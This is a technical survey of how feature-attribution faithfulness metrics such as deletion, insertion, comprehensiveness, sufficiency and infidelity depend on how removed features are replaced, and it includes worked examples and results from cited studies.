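# Faithfulness metrics for feature attribution and their dependence on how features are removed

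## Feature attributions and what it means to remove a feature

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. They give each feature of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a column of a table, a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. The list of scores is called an attribution. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. Faithfulness metrics are meant to show which attribution best reflects what the model relied on.

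The most familiar case is an image classifier such as Inception V4, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with more than 80% accuracy. For a photograph of a goldfinch, it computes a score for every class. An attribution then gives each pixel a number for the class "goldfinch" that is large and positive if the pixel raised the score, large and negative if it lowered the score, and near zero if it made little difference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows one such attribution as a heat map that highlights the green background around the bird. The network may treat foliage as evidence for goldfinches, or the attribution method may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the heat map alone.

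Models of tabular data are simpler, but they present the same difficulty. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on the health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model multiplies each of four inputs (age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference) by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds the results. A natural attribution for input $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $x_i$ is the person's value and $\mu_i$ is the average in the data. A person of average age then scores zero for age, however large the coefficient. Even for a model this simple, we can't say how much age mattered without first choosing what to compare the person's age with.

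### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate because an explanation can have either without the other. They worry, for example, that a judge could read a model's prediction about reoffending alongside a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasons.

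An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

A heat map can look convincing without showing which features a network uses. In a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit. A network trained on these images reaches over 99% accuracy. An edge detector, which ignores the network, traces the digit neatly and produces the heat map most people would prefer, while a real attribution method marks the corner. Deleting the patch from the test images confirms that the network depends heavily on it.

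The correct answer is known in that experiment because the experimenters planted it, but it is not known for an ordinary trained network. The network's weights can be inspected, but no agreed procedure turns millions of weights into a correct ranking of pixels. People cannot supply the ranking either. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Hand-drawn outlines of the bird do not help, because they show what a model should use, and an explanation must also cover wrong predictions.

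The remaining evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers using proxies that rest on different assumptions and reaching conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. The dominant proxy for attributions is erasure. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked features should change the output, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they decline to endorse. They also expect any explanation to deviate from the model somewhere, since it is an approximation and loses information, and they recommend measuring faithfulness by degrees.

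### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

A trained model is a function of a fixed number of inputs, and most models cannot produce an output unless every input has a value. Removing the age term from the linear mortality model is the same as entering an age of zero, so the result is the prediction for a newborn. Removing part of an image is also difficult, more so than deleting a word from a sentence. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a continuous grid of pixels, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no way to leave out part of an image and have such a network ignore the gap.

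*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) states the problem in general form, as part of a framework that clarifies how explanation methods relate to one another. An explanation by removal needs a function $F(x_S)$, where $x_S$ denotes the values of the features in a subset $S$. This function must return an output for any subset, ignore all values outside it, and agree with the original model $f$ when the subset contains every feature. Training usually produces only $f$, and many different functions $F$ agree with it on the full feature set. Choosing one means choosing a removal operation, the rule for representing a feature's absence. If the rule replaces the feature with a substitute value or image, that substitute is called the baseline.

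### What takes the feature's place

The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to zero, which in an image usually means black. This changes nothing if the value was already zero, as in a black pixel. Zero may also have a meaning in the data. In a patient's record, for example, a blood sugar of zero is a fatal level rather than a missing measurement. In photographs, black squares add edges and patterns. Jain and colleagues found that as they blacked out patches, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, drifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". The altered image is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data, so the output may reflect that difference rather than the missing feature.

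Replacing a feature with its dataset mean gives a flat, neutral color in an image or the mean income in a table. This avoids extreme values and discards whatever made the input unusual. A feature already near its mean hardly changes.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. This erases fine texture and sharp edges but keeps overall color and large shapes. Covert and colleagues note that a mountain is still quite recognizable after blurring. They argue that blurring does not fully remove any feature, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

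"Noise" can refer to two operations. One replaces the pixel with a random value, which destroys both the original value and its relation to the neighboring pixels and leaves a grain that photographs do not have. The other adds a random amount to the existing value, which preserves some information about the original, though less as the noise gets stronger.

Replacing a removed feature with its value from another training example gives a real value, but the resulting combination may be unrealistic, such as one person's very large waist with another's very low body mass index. In images, the borrowed region brings its own content. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) observe in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that this content inevitably corresponds to some other class, so the composite can push the model's prediction towards what the donor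 image showed.

Generative fills are meant to avoid both strange textures and clashing content. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, paints the gap to match its surroundings, but in doing so it can restore the evidence that was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a husky only by the snow behind it. Whether we remove the snow or the dog, the generative model fills the gap with snow, so the picture looks natural but still contains the only evidence the classifier uses.

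Vision transformers can come closer to actually removing a feature. These networks cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the unwanted patches, so the remaining patches kept their content and positions, and no new color or texture was introduced. Convolutional networks cannot do this, although some tree-based models have a comparable internal method. Zeroing out features throughout training can also teach a model to treat zero as a sign that a feature is absent.

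### Replacement that ignores or respects the remaining features

One distinction cuts across this whole list. Marginal replacement ignores the features that remain. It draws the absent ones from their distribution in the data as a whole and averages the model's output:

$$F_{\text{marginal}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Conditional replacement draws only values that go with the known ones:

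$$F_{\text{conditional}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Replacing removed features with values from a random training example or with the dataset mean is a marginal method, while filling them in with a generative model is a conditional one. The two formulas agree if the features are statistically independent, but features in real data seldom are.

When Chen and colleagues explained the mortality model's predictions, they included a fifth feature, body mass index, which the model does not use. It scored exactly zero under marginal replacement, but under conditional replacement it received credit and the other features' share shrank, because a person's body mass index reveals a good deal about inputs the model does use.

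Crediting a feature the model doesn't use looks like an error if the aim is to describe the model. Chen and colleagues accept that, but they defend conditional replacement when the aim is to learn about the world from the data. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Ranking the genes with conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 than ranking them with marginal replacement. Covert and colleagues add that conditional replacement is the only option consistent with the probability distribution of the data, but they concede that users interested in the model's mechanism may prefer something else. In the body-mass case, marginal replacement better fits the definition of faithfulness given earlier, although it requires querying the model about people who could not exist.

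In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant clearest, and it draws each absent feature independently of all the others. This variant produces impossible combinations even more readily than ordinary marginal replacement, so human preference does not settle how features should be removed.

Computing time used to be a drawback of the conditional version, which needs a separate estimate for each of a very large number of subsets. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) obtained these estimates from TabPFN, a network already trained to make predictions on new tables, without retraining it for each subset. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best method in a fraction of the running time.

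### The removal step inside attribution methods

Most of the methods that faithfulness metrics compare contain a removal operation or a baseline themselves, sometimes in plain view and sometimes not.

The gradient method, also called saliency, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It removes no features and has no baseline. It can miss a feature the network depends on, because the score may have levelled off near the actual input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. It has no baseline either.

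Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. The product is an estimate of how far the score would fall if that pixel went to zero, and for a linear model the estimate is exact, so a zero baseline sits inside the method without anyone having to name it. Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit. The user picks a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and the method adds up gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image $x$:

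$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore score zero.

Occlusion covers one region at a time, usually with zeros, and records the drop in the class score. RISE covers many random regions at once, also with zeros, and scores each region by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME also removes regions at random, then fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which regions were present. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution. LIME fills missing image regions with a default color such as gray, and draws replacement values for tabular data at random.

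Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In feature attribution, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output from adding that feature to those already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. This calculation requires an output for every subset of features, but the definition doesn't specify how to obtain one, so any removal operation works. KernelSHAP, a popular implementation, uses marginal replacement.

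Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, under rules meant to conserve the total. It has no explicit removal operation, but Sarpong and Commey list a known result that one of its variants is equivalent to gradient times input for networks of a simple type. In that case, the variant has the same implicit zero baseline as gradient times input. Grad-CAM removes nothing and uses no baseline. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score and adds the weighted maps into a coarse heat map.

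Many of these methods are closely related. The framework of Covert and colleagues covers 26 of them and describes each by how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it condenses the results into scores. Occlusion, RISE and LIME for images remove features in nearly the same way but differ in how they condense the results. Five other methods, including KernelSHAP, compute Shapley values for the same model output and differ only in how they remove features.

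The scores depend on how features are removed. When Covert and colleagues varied the removal method on a census dataset, default values and uniformly random values gave explanations very different from the rest. On handwritten digits, the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, and most of the combinations they tried highlighted that gap. When removal sets pixels to zero, the blank pixels in the gap always score zero because removing them changes nothing.

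Metrics that test attributions by erasing features also need a removal operation. Blücher and colleagues observe that such metrics share all the design choices of the operation they use. A test by Chen and colleagues on loan applicants shows how closely a metric and an attribution method can match. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the dataset mean, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Rankings from marginal Shapley values produced the largest falls by a wide margin. But for this kind of model the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ moves to its mean, so no other ranking could have done better. It is therefore unclear how much of a score on such a test reflects faithfulness to the model and how much reflects a shared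 choice of what replaces a removed feature.

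## How deletion and insertion scores are computed, and what the altered inputs do to them

In their loan test, Chen and colleagues replaced an applicant's top-ranked features and measured how far the output fell. Deletion, the most common faithfulness metric, extends this test by continuing to remove features until none are left and recording the output at every stage. Insertion does the reverse, starting from an input with every feature removed and restoring the features a few at a time.

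### From a ranking to a score

Both tests begin by sorting the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so testers usually work through the ranking in batches. Let $S_k$ be the features in the first $k$ of $K$ batches, and $\bar S_k$ all the others. As before, $F$ is the model's output when only some features are present. The deletion score is

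$$D = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} F(x_{\bar S_k}),$$

and the insertion score is

$$I = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} F(x_{S_k}).$$

Deletion starts at the original input and ends at the baseline. A good ranking should make the output drop early, so a low $D$ is better. Insertion starts at the baseline and ends at the original input. A good ranking should make the output rise early, so a high $I$ is better. The outputs form a curve when plotted against the fraction of features removed or restored. Many papers report the area under this curve, which differs from the average only in how it weights the two end points.

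The output is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the unaltered image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the logit, the raw class score before conversion to probabilities. The choice matters because probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "goldfinch" can fall because the bird has been removed, but also because the altered image now resembles something else.

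Both tests use only the order of the attribution scores, not their sizes. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled one heat map to make it more and more concentrated. The versions looked very different, but their deletion and insertion scores were the same because the ranking of the pixels had not changed.

### Pixel flipping and its successors

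Bach and colleagues (2015) used an early form of the test, pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a network on MNIST digits, coding white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, until it reached 99.2% accuracy. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The score for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, but very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

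Flipping a pixel, however, gives it the opposite value instead of removing it, and that value may be evidence for another digit. Flipping the highest-scoring background pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite, and Bach and colleagues warn that a gray box may hide a flower but not a gray road or a koala's fur.

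Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most important first, until they had changed 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They chose random values because they wanted to count a region as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

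$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. Higher is better. The original output $f(x^{(0)})$ is the same for every ranking of an image, so the AOPC equals the average original output minus the average deletion score over the same steps. The two measures therefore put attribution methods in the same order.

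Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three photograph collections that Samek and colleagues tested. The gradient method did worse than a random ranking on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least at first. Both tests used the same classifier, which was trained on images from MIT Places. Samek and colleagues think the gradients were less informative on SUN397 because training had not properly shaped the network's behavior on such images. If so, a photograph can be an out-of-distribution input even before any pixels are removed.

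*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion in their current form, along with the attribution method of the same name. The deletion test sets pixels to zero in batches until the whole image is blank. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels.

Deletion and insertion used different removal operations for practical reasons. Restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates outlines, and a classifier may take an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring avoids most of these sharp edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. It works less well for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The two scores therefore differ in what replaces a missing pixel, as well as in whether pixels are removed or restored.

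On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME came next with 0.122 and 0.694, followed by Grad-CAM and then occlusion. The order was the same on both metrics and on a second network. RISE sets pixels to zero when it computes its attributions, as the deletion test does, so this matched removal may partly explain its lead on deletion. Its lead on insertion needs another explanation, because that test used blurring.

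The two metrics do not always rank methods in the same order. When Gomez and colleagues compared six kinds of heat map for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the best deletion score but came fourth on insertion.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

Tests on text often use a single removal instead of a whole curve. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, evaluate rationales, which are the snippets of a text that supposedly led the model to its prediction. If $R$ is the rationale and $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

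$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone}).$$

High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction should weaken without the rationale. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because a low value is good and means that the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does.

A tester can apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to an attribution by treating the top-ranked words as the rationale. Comprehensiveness then corresponds to one point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to one point on an insertion curve. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) instead remove the words one at a time and average over all the steps. They define comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the most important words are removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the least important words are removed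 first.

Deleting words is easy, but the remaining fragments may be unlike anything in the training text. Edin and colleagues replace each word, where possible, with a mask token, a placeholder that some language models encounter in training. DeYoung and colleagues proposed their own measures but called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Why deletion and insertion can prefer different rankings

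Adding the original values of the top-ranked features to a baseline input gives the same result as removing all the other features from the original input. If both tests remove features in the same way, insertion passes through the same inputs as deletion that starts with the least important features, but in reverse order, so the model's average output is the same for both.

This equality requires the full curve, including both end points. Gevaert and colleagues, who point out the correspondence, stop deletion after 15% of the pixels to limit the effect of strange inputs. Least-important-first deletion then covers only nearly complete images, so its average no longer matches that of a full insertion curve. The equality also fails for the original RISE scores, because they use zeros for deletion and blurring for insertion. It can hold for the 2026 evaluation in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which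 fills missing pixels with the mean of each color channel in both tests.

Even with a single removal operation, the best ranking for deletion may not be the best for insertion. For example, suppose a model with three features outputs 0.1 when all are absent. The output rises by 0.5 if feature 1, feature 2, or both are present, and by 0.4 if feature 3 is present.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
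|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.675 |

The ranking 3, 1, 2 scores 0.575 on deletion, and no other ranking beats it. Removing feature 1 first leaves the output unchanged because feature 2 is still present and has the same effect, whereas removing feature 3 first lowers the output. On insertion, no ranking beats 1, 3, 2, which scores 0.675. Adding feature 1 to an empty input raises the output by 0.5, while adding feature 3 raises it by only 0.4. No single ranking is therefore best on both metrics.

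This happens because features 1 and 2 are redundant. In a photograph of two goldfinches, covering either bird may barely change the prediction, because the other bird alone is enough to produce it. For the bird on the left, deletion starts by measuring how much the model's output falls without it, and insertion starts by measuring how much the output rises when only that bird is shown. Both measurements are reasonable, and the two scores can disagree without either test being wrong.

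Redundancy is not the only cause of such a reversal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model whose output never falls when a feature is added. With all four features, the output is 20. Features 2 and 3 alone give 7, and features 3 and 4 alone give 6, so 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency. But removing features 2 and 3 leaves an output of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves only 1, so 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness.

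The best possible score also depends on how the model combines its features. Edin and colleagues compare two small models, each with two pairs of features, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In one model, either feature of a pair is enough to add the pair's weight to the output, and the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6. In the other, both features must be present, so removing either one removes the pair's whole weight, and the best possible value is 0.925. They also searched every possible ranking of the words in short Yelp reviews and found that the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the first language model but poor for the second, so they propose rescaling the scores before comparing models.

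The same problem affects a recent medical comparison. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumors in MRI scans. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM heat maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The second version scored better on insertion (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better) but worse on deletion (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). Neither difference is larger than the standard deviations across the five test groups, which were 0.06 to 0.07. Because the two versions are different models, the scores may reflect how each network combines evidence as well as the quality of its heat maps.

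### Missingness bias

The three-feature example specifies a sensible output for every combination of features, but an image classifier may not give a sensible output when parts of the image are blanked out. Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the blanked regions themselves rather than by the loss of what they contained.

In their main experiment, they removed more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs, either at random, most important first, or least important first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

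On intact images, each network spread its predictions fairly evenly over the ImageNet classes. Blacking out a random half of each image concentrated the ResNet's predictions in "maze", "crossword puzzle" and a few other unrelated classes, while the transformer's predictions stayed close to even. The order in which parts of the image were removed made little difference.

Individual predictions showed the same contrast. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, which should have had little effect. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same, and when it changed, the new one tended to be related. For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's predictions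 under different removals included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while the transformer predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing a patch. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two effects. A ResNet trained throughout on images with blacked-out patches changed its predictions much less readily, while the same training made little difference to the transformer. Convolutional networks can evidently handle black patches if they have been trained on them, but most of the networks that researchers want to explain have not been.

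Missingness bias can prevent a removal test from distinguishing a real attribution from a random one. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For a ResNet and a transformer, they compared four rankings: LIME's explanation of that network, LIME's explanation of a separately trained copy, LIME's explanation of the other type of network, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, LIME's explanation of the network itself changed predictions most often, followed by its explanation of the copy, and the other two rankings had little effect.

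The ResNet result can be read in two ways. Jain and colleagues think the black patches did so much damage during the test that their position hardly mattered. But LIME also blanks out patches to compute its scores, so its explanations of the ResNet may have been poor to begin with. When the experimenters repeated LIME with eight different fill colors, the top-ranked patches for the ResNet agreed between colors barely more than random choices would. The test and the explanations are probably both at fault, but a deletion score alone can't show whether the problem is one, the other or both.

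The bias also affects scores that use probabilities. Black squares that raise the score for "crossword puzzle" reduce the probability of every other class, including the original one. The deletion curve then falls, which makes the ranking look better even if the evidence for the original class is still visible.

### How much of each score comes from strange images

Deletion starts from the original photograph, while insertion starts from a blank or blurred one. The early steps strongly influence both scores, and in deletion the images at those steps are still close to the one the attribution is supposed to explain. Fel and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, and Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion for this reason.

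Picard and colleagues measured how strange the altered images become. They ran both tests on a ResNet-50 with eleven ways of replacing pixels, including black, noise, average colors and shuffled pixels. At each step, they measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. A small distance means the network represents the altered image in much the same way as a training image.

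Picard and colleagues then marked the steps in which 80% of the area under each curve accumulates. For insertion, these steps consisted mostly of images far from the training data, so they conclude that about 80% of the insertion score comes from highly out-of-distribution images. For deletion, most of the area came from a small number of early steps with images much closer to the training data.

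The shapes of the curves partly explain this. In deletion, the output should fall quickly, so most of the area comes from the nearly intact images at the start. In insertion, the output should rise quickly and stay high while much of the image is still missing, so half-restored images contribute a lot of the area.

Strange inputs can affect the deletion score even when they add little to the area. If black patches make the network's output collapse, most of the area comes from the earlier, familiar images, but the score is low because the network handles the later, strange ones badly. A step's share of the area can also differ from its share of the disagreement between methods. If every ranking gives the same output at a step, that step may add a lot to every score but nothing to the differences between them.

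The distances may explain why insertion rankings look stable. Picard and colleagues found that deletion ranked attribution methods very differently depending on the replacement, while the insertion ranking for the ResNet changed much less. Insertion always begins with an image that is far from the training data. They argue that the methods that do well are those that return the network to inputs like its training data in the fewest steps, and these may be the same methods whichever replacement is used. If so, the ranking is stable because every insertion test starts far from the training data, and its stability is not evidence that it is right. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

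Novello and colleagues observe that spread-out heat maps do better on insertion, because they restore more of the secondary evidence early, while sharper maps do better on deletion. They suggest that this is why RISE does so well on insertion. In the insertion results of Fel and colleagues, RISE came first in all four sets of scores, with values between 0.44 and 0.55. Occlusion scored lower than a random baseline in three of the four. Since occlusion directly measures the effect of covering each region, it seems unlikely to be less informative about a network than chance. More plausibly, insertion depends heavily on how quickly the restored regions form a recognizable picture.

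None of the eleven replacements behind the 80% figure was a blur, which is what the original insertion test uses. Gomez and colleagues plotted a ResNet-50's internal features in two dimensions for 100 bird photographs as they went through both tests. Blurred images moved away from the ordinary photographs, but apparently less far than images with black regions, which were already distant when 40% of the picture was missing. Such plots distort distances, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that insertion from a blurred image may be less affected than the 80% figure implies. Picard and colleagues also found that insertion rankings were less stable across replacements on a vision transformer than on the ResNet.

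A completely replaced image is often not neutral either. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet images containing only the replacement, it confidently predicted particular classes for most of the replacements they tried. The image at the start of an insertion curve or the end of a deletion curve can therefore contain evidence for some class.

Gentler replacements do not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues measured how much information each replacement removed by recording how far the network's class scores shrank as the replacement covered more of the image. The replacements that removed the most information also pushed the images furthest from the training data, while those that kept the images closer to that data left more of the information in place.

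## Infidelity and other metrics that compare attributions with changes in output

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of attribution scores, so they can't test whether a pixel with a score of 4 matters about twice as much as one with a score of 2, as it should. Several other metrics also test the sizes of the scores. The tester changes the input, uses the attribution to predict how much the output will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change.

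### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a general metric of this kind, which they call infidelity. For an attribution $\phi$ of a model $f$ at an input $x$, it is

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The perturbation $I$ lists the amount to subtract from each feature. The product $I^\top\phi$ multiplies each amount by the feature's score and adds the results, which gives the fall in output that the attribution predicts. The actual fall is $f(x) - f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better, and zero means the attribution predicts every change exactly.

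The tester chooses the distribution of $I$. To replace some features with a baseline $x'$, the tester sets $I_i = x_i - x'_i$ for those features and zero for the rest. Removal with any fixed baseline is therefore a special case, but $I$ can also be a small perturbation that removes no features.

The choice of perturbation can change which attribution scores better, even for a very simple model. For example, $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ outputs 7 at the point $(2, 1)$, and its gradient there is $(4, 3)$. We can compare this gradient with the attribution $(2, 3)$ under two perturbations, each of which changes one feature at a time.

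| Perturbation | Actual falls in output | Gradient (4, 3) predicts | Its infidelity | (2, 3) predicts | Its infidelity |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Set each feature to zero in turn | 4, 3 | 8, 3 | 8 | 4, 3 | 0 |
| Lower each feature by 0.1 in turn | 0.39, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.00005 | 0.2, 0.3 | about 0.018 |

The two attributions differ because $x_1^2$ is curved. Its slope at $x_1 = 2$ is 4, but its average slope between 0 and 2 is only 2. The gradient describes what small changes do, and $(2, 3)$ describes what removal does. Both descriptions are correct, and each beats the other under its own perturbation. (Strictly, the best attribution for steps of 0.1 is $(3.9, 3)$, which approaches the gradient as the steps shrink.)

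The example also shows that infidelity depends on the units of the scores. The formula is written for scores that are rates, the change in output per unit change in the feature. Occlusion scores are instead amounts of change in the output. Zeroing the first feature lowers the output by 4 and zeroing the second lowers it by 3, so occlusion's attribution is $(4, 3)$, the same as the gradient. If a tester treats these amounts as rates, occlusion has an infidelity of 8 even on the perturbation that produced its scores. Yeh and colleagues call rates "local" explanations and amounts "global" ones, and they compare the two groups separately. For amounts, they replace $I$ in the product $I^\top\phi$ with a list of ones and zeros that marks which features were removed.

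Units also affect rankings. The rates $(2, 3)$ rank the second feature first, but zeroing the first feature lowers the output more. An attribution with perfect infidelity can therefore have a worse deletion score than the same attribution multiplied by the input.

### The attribution that minimizes infidelity

For a given distribution of perturbations, we can calculate the best possible attribution directly. Write $\Delta(I)$ for the actual fall, $f(x) - f(x-I)$. Infidelity is then the mean squared error of a linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the regression's inputs, the falls in output are its targets, and the attribution scores are its coefficients. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives

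$$\mathbb{E}\left[I\left(I^\top\phi - \Delta(I)\right)\right] = 0,$$

and solving for $\phi$ gives

$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I I^\top\right]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[I\,\Delta(I)\right].$$

In the example, zeroing each feature in turn makes $I$ either $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ with equal probability. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$ is $(4, 1.5)$. Dividing each entry of this vector by the matching diagonal entry gives $(2, 3)$.

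Yeh and colleagues also write this solution in terms of gradients. The fall $\Delta(I)$ equals $I^\top g(I)$, where $g(I)$ is the model's average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$. Substituting this into the formula makes $\phi^*$ a weighted average of $g(I)$ over many perturbations, so they describe the optimum as a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

The matrix has an inverse only if the perturbations vary every feature. In an image of a handwritten digit, setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so its entry in $I$ is always zero and its score could take any value without affecting infidelity. Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by solving for amounts instead of rates, or by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

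Several existing attribution methods turn out to be the optimum for some perturbation:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Move the whole input to one fixed baseline | Any attribution whose amounts add up to the total change in output |
| Lower one feature at a time by a vanishingly small step | The gradient |
| Set one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion, once the rates are multiplied by the input |
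| Set random subsets to zero, with the weights used by KernelSHAP | Shapley values, once the rates are multiplied by the input |

Under the perturbation in the first row, more than one attribution can have the lowest infidelity. Integrated gradients satisfies the condition, as does layer-wise relevance propagation according to Yeh and colleagues, so both have an infidelity of zero even if they divide the total differently. Under each of the other three perturbations, only one attribution has the lowest infidelity. If a tester sets random subsets to zero with KernelSHAP's weights, for example, that attribution is the Shapley values, whatever the model.

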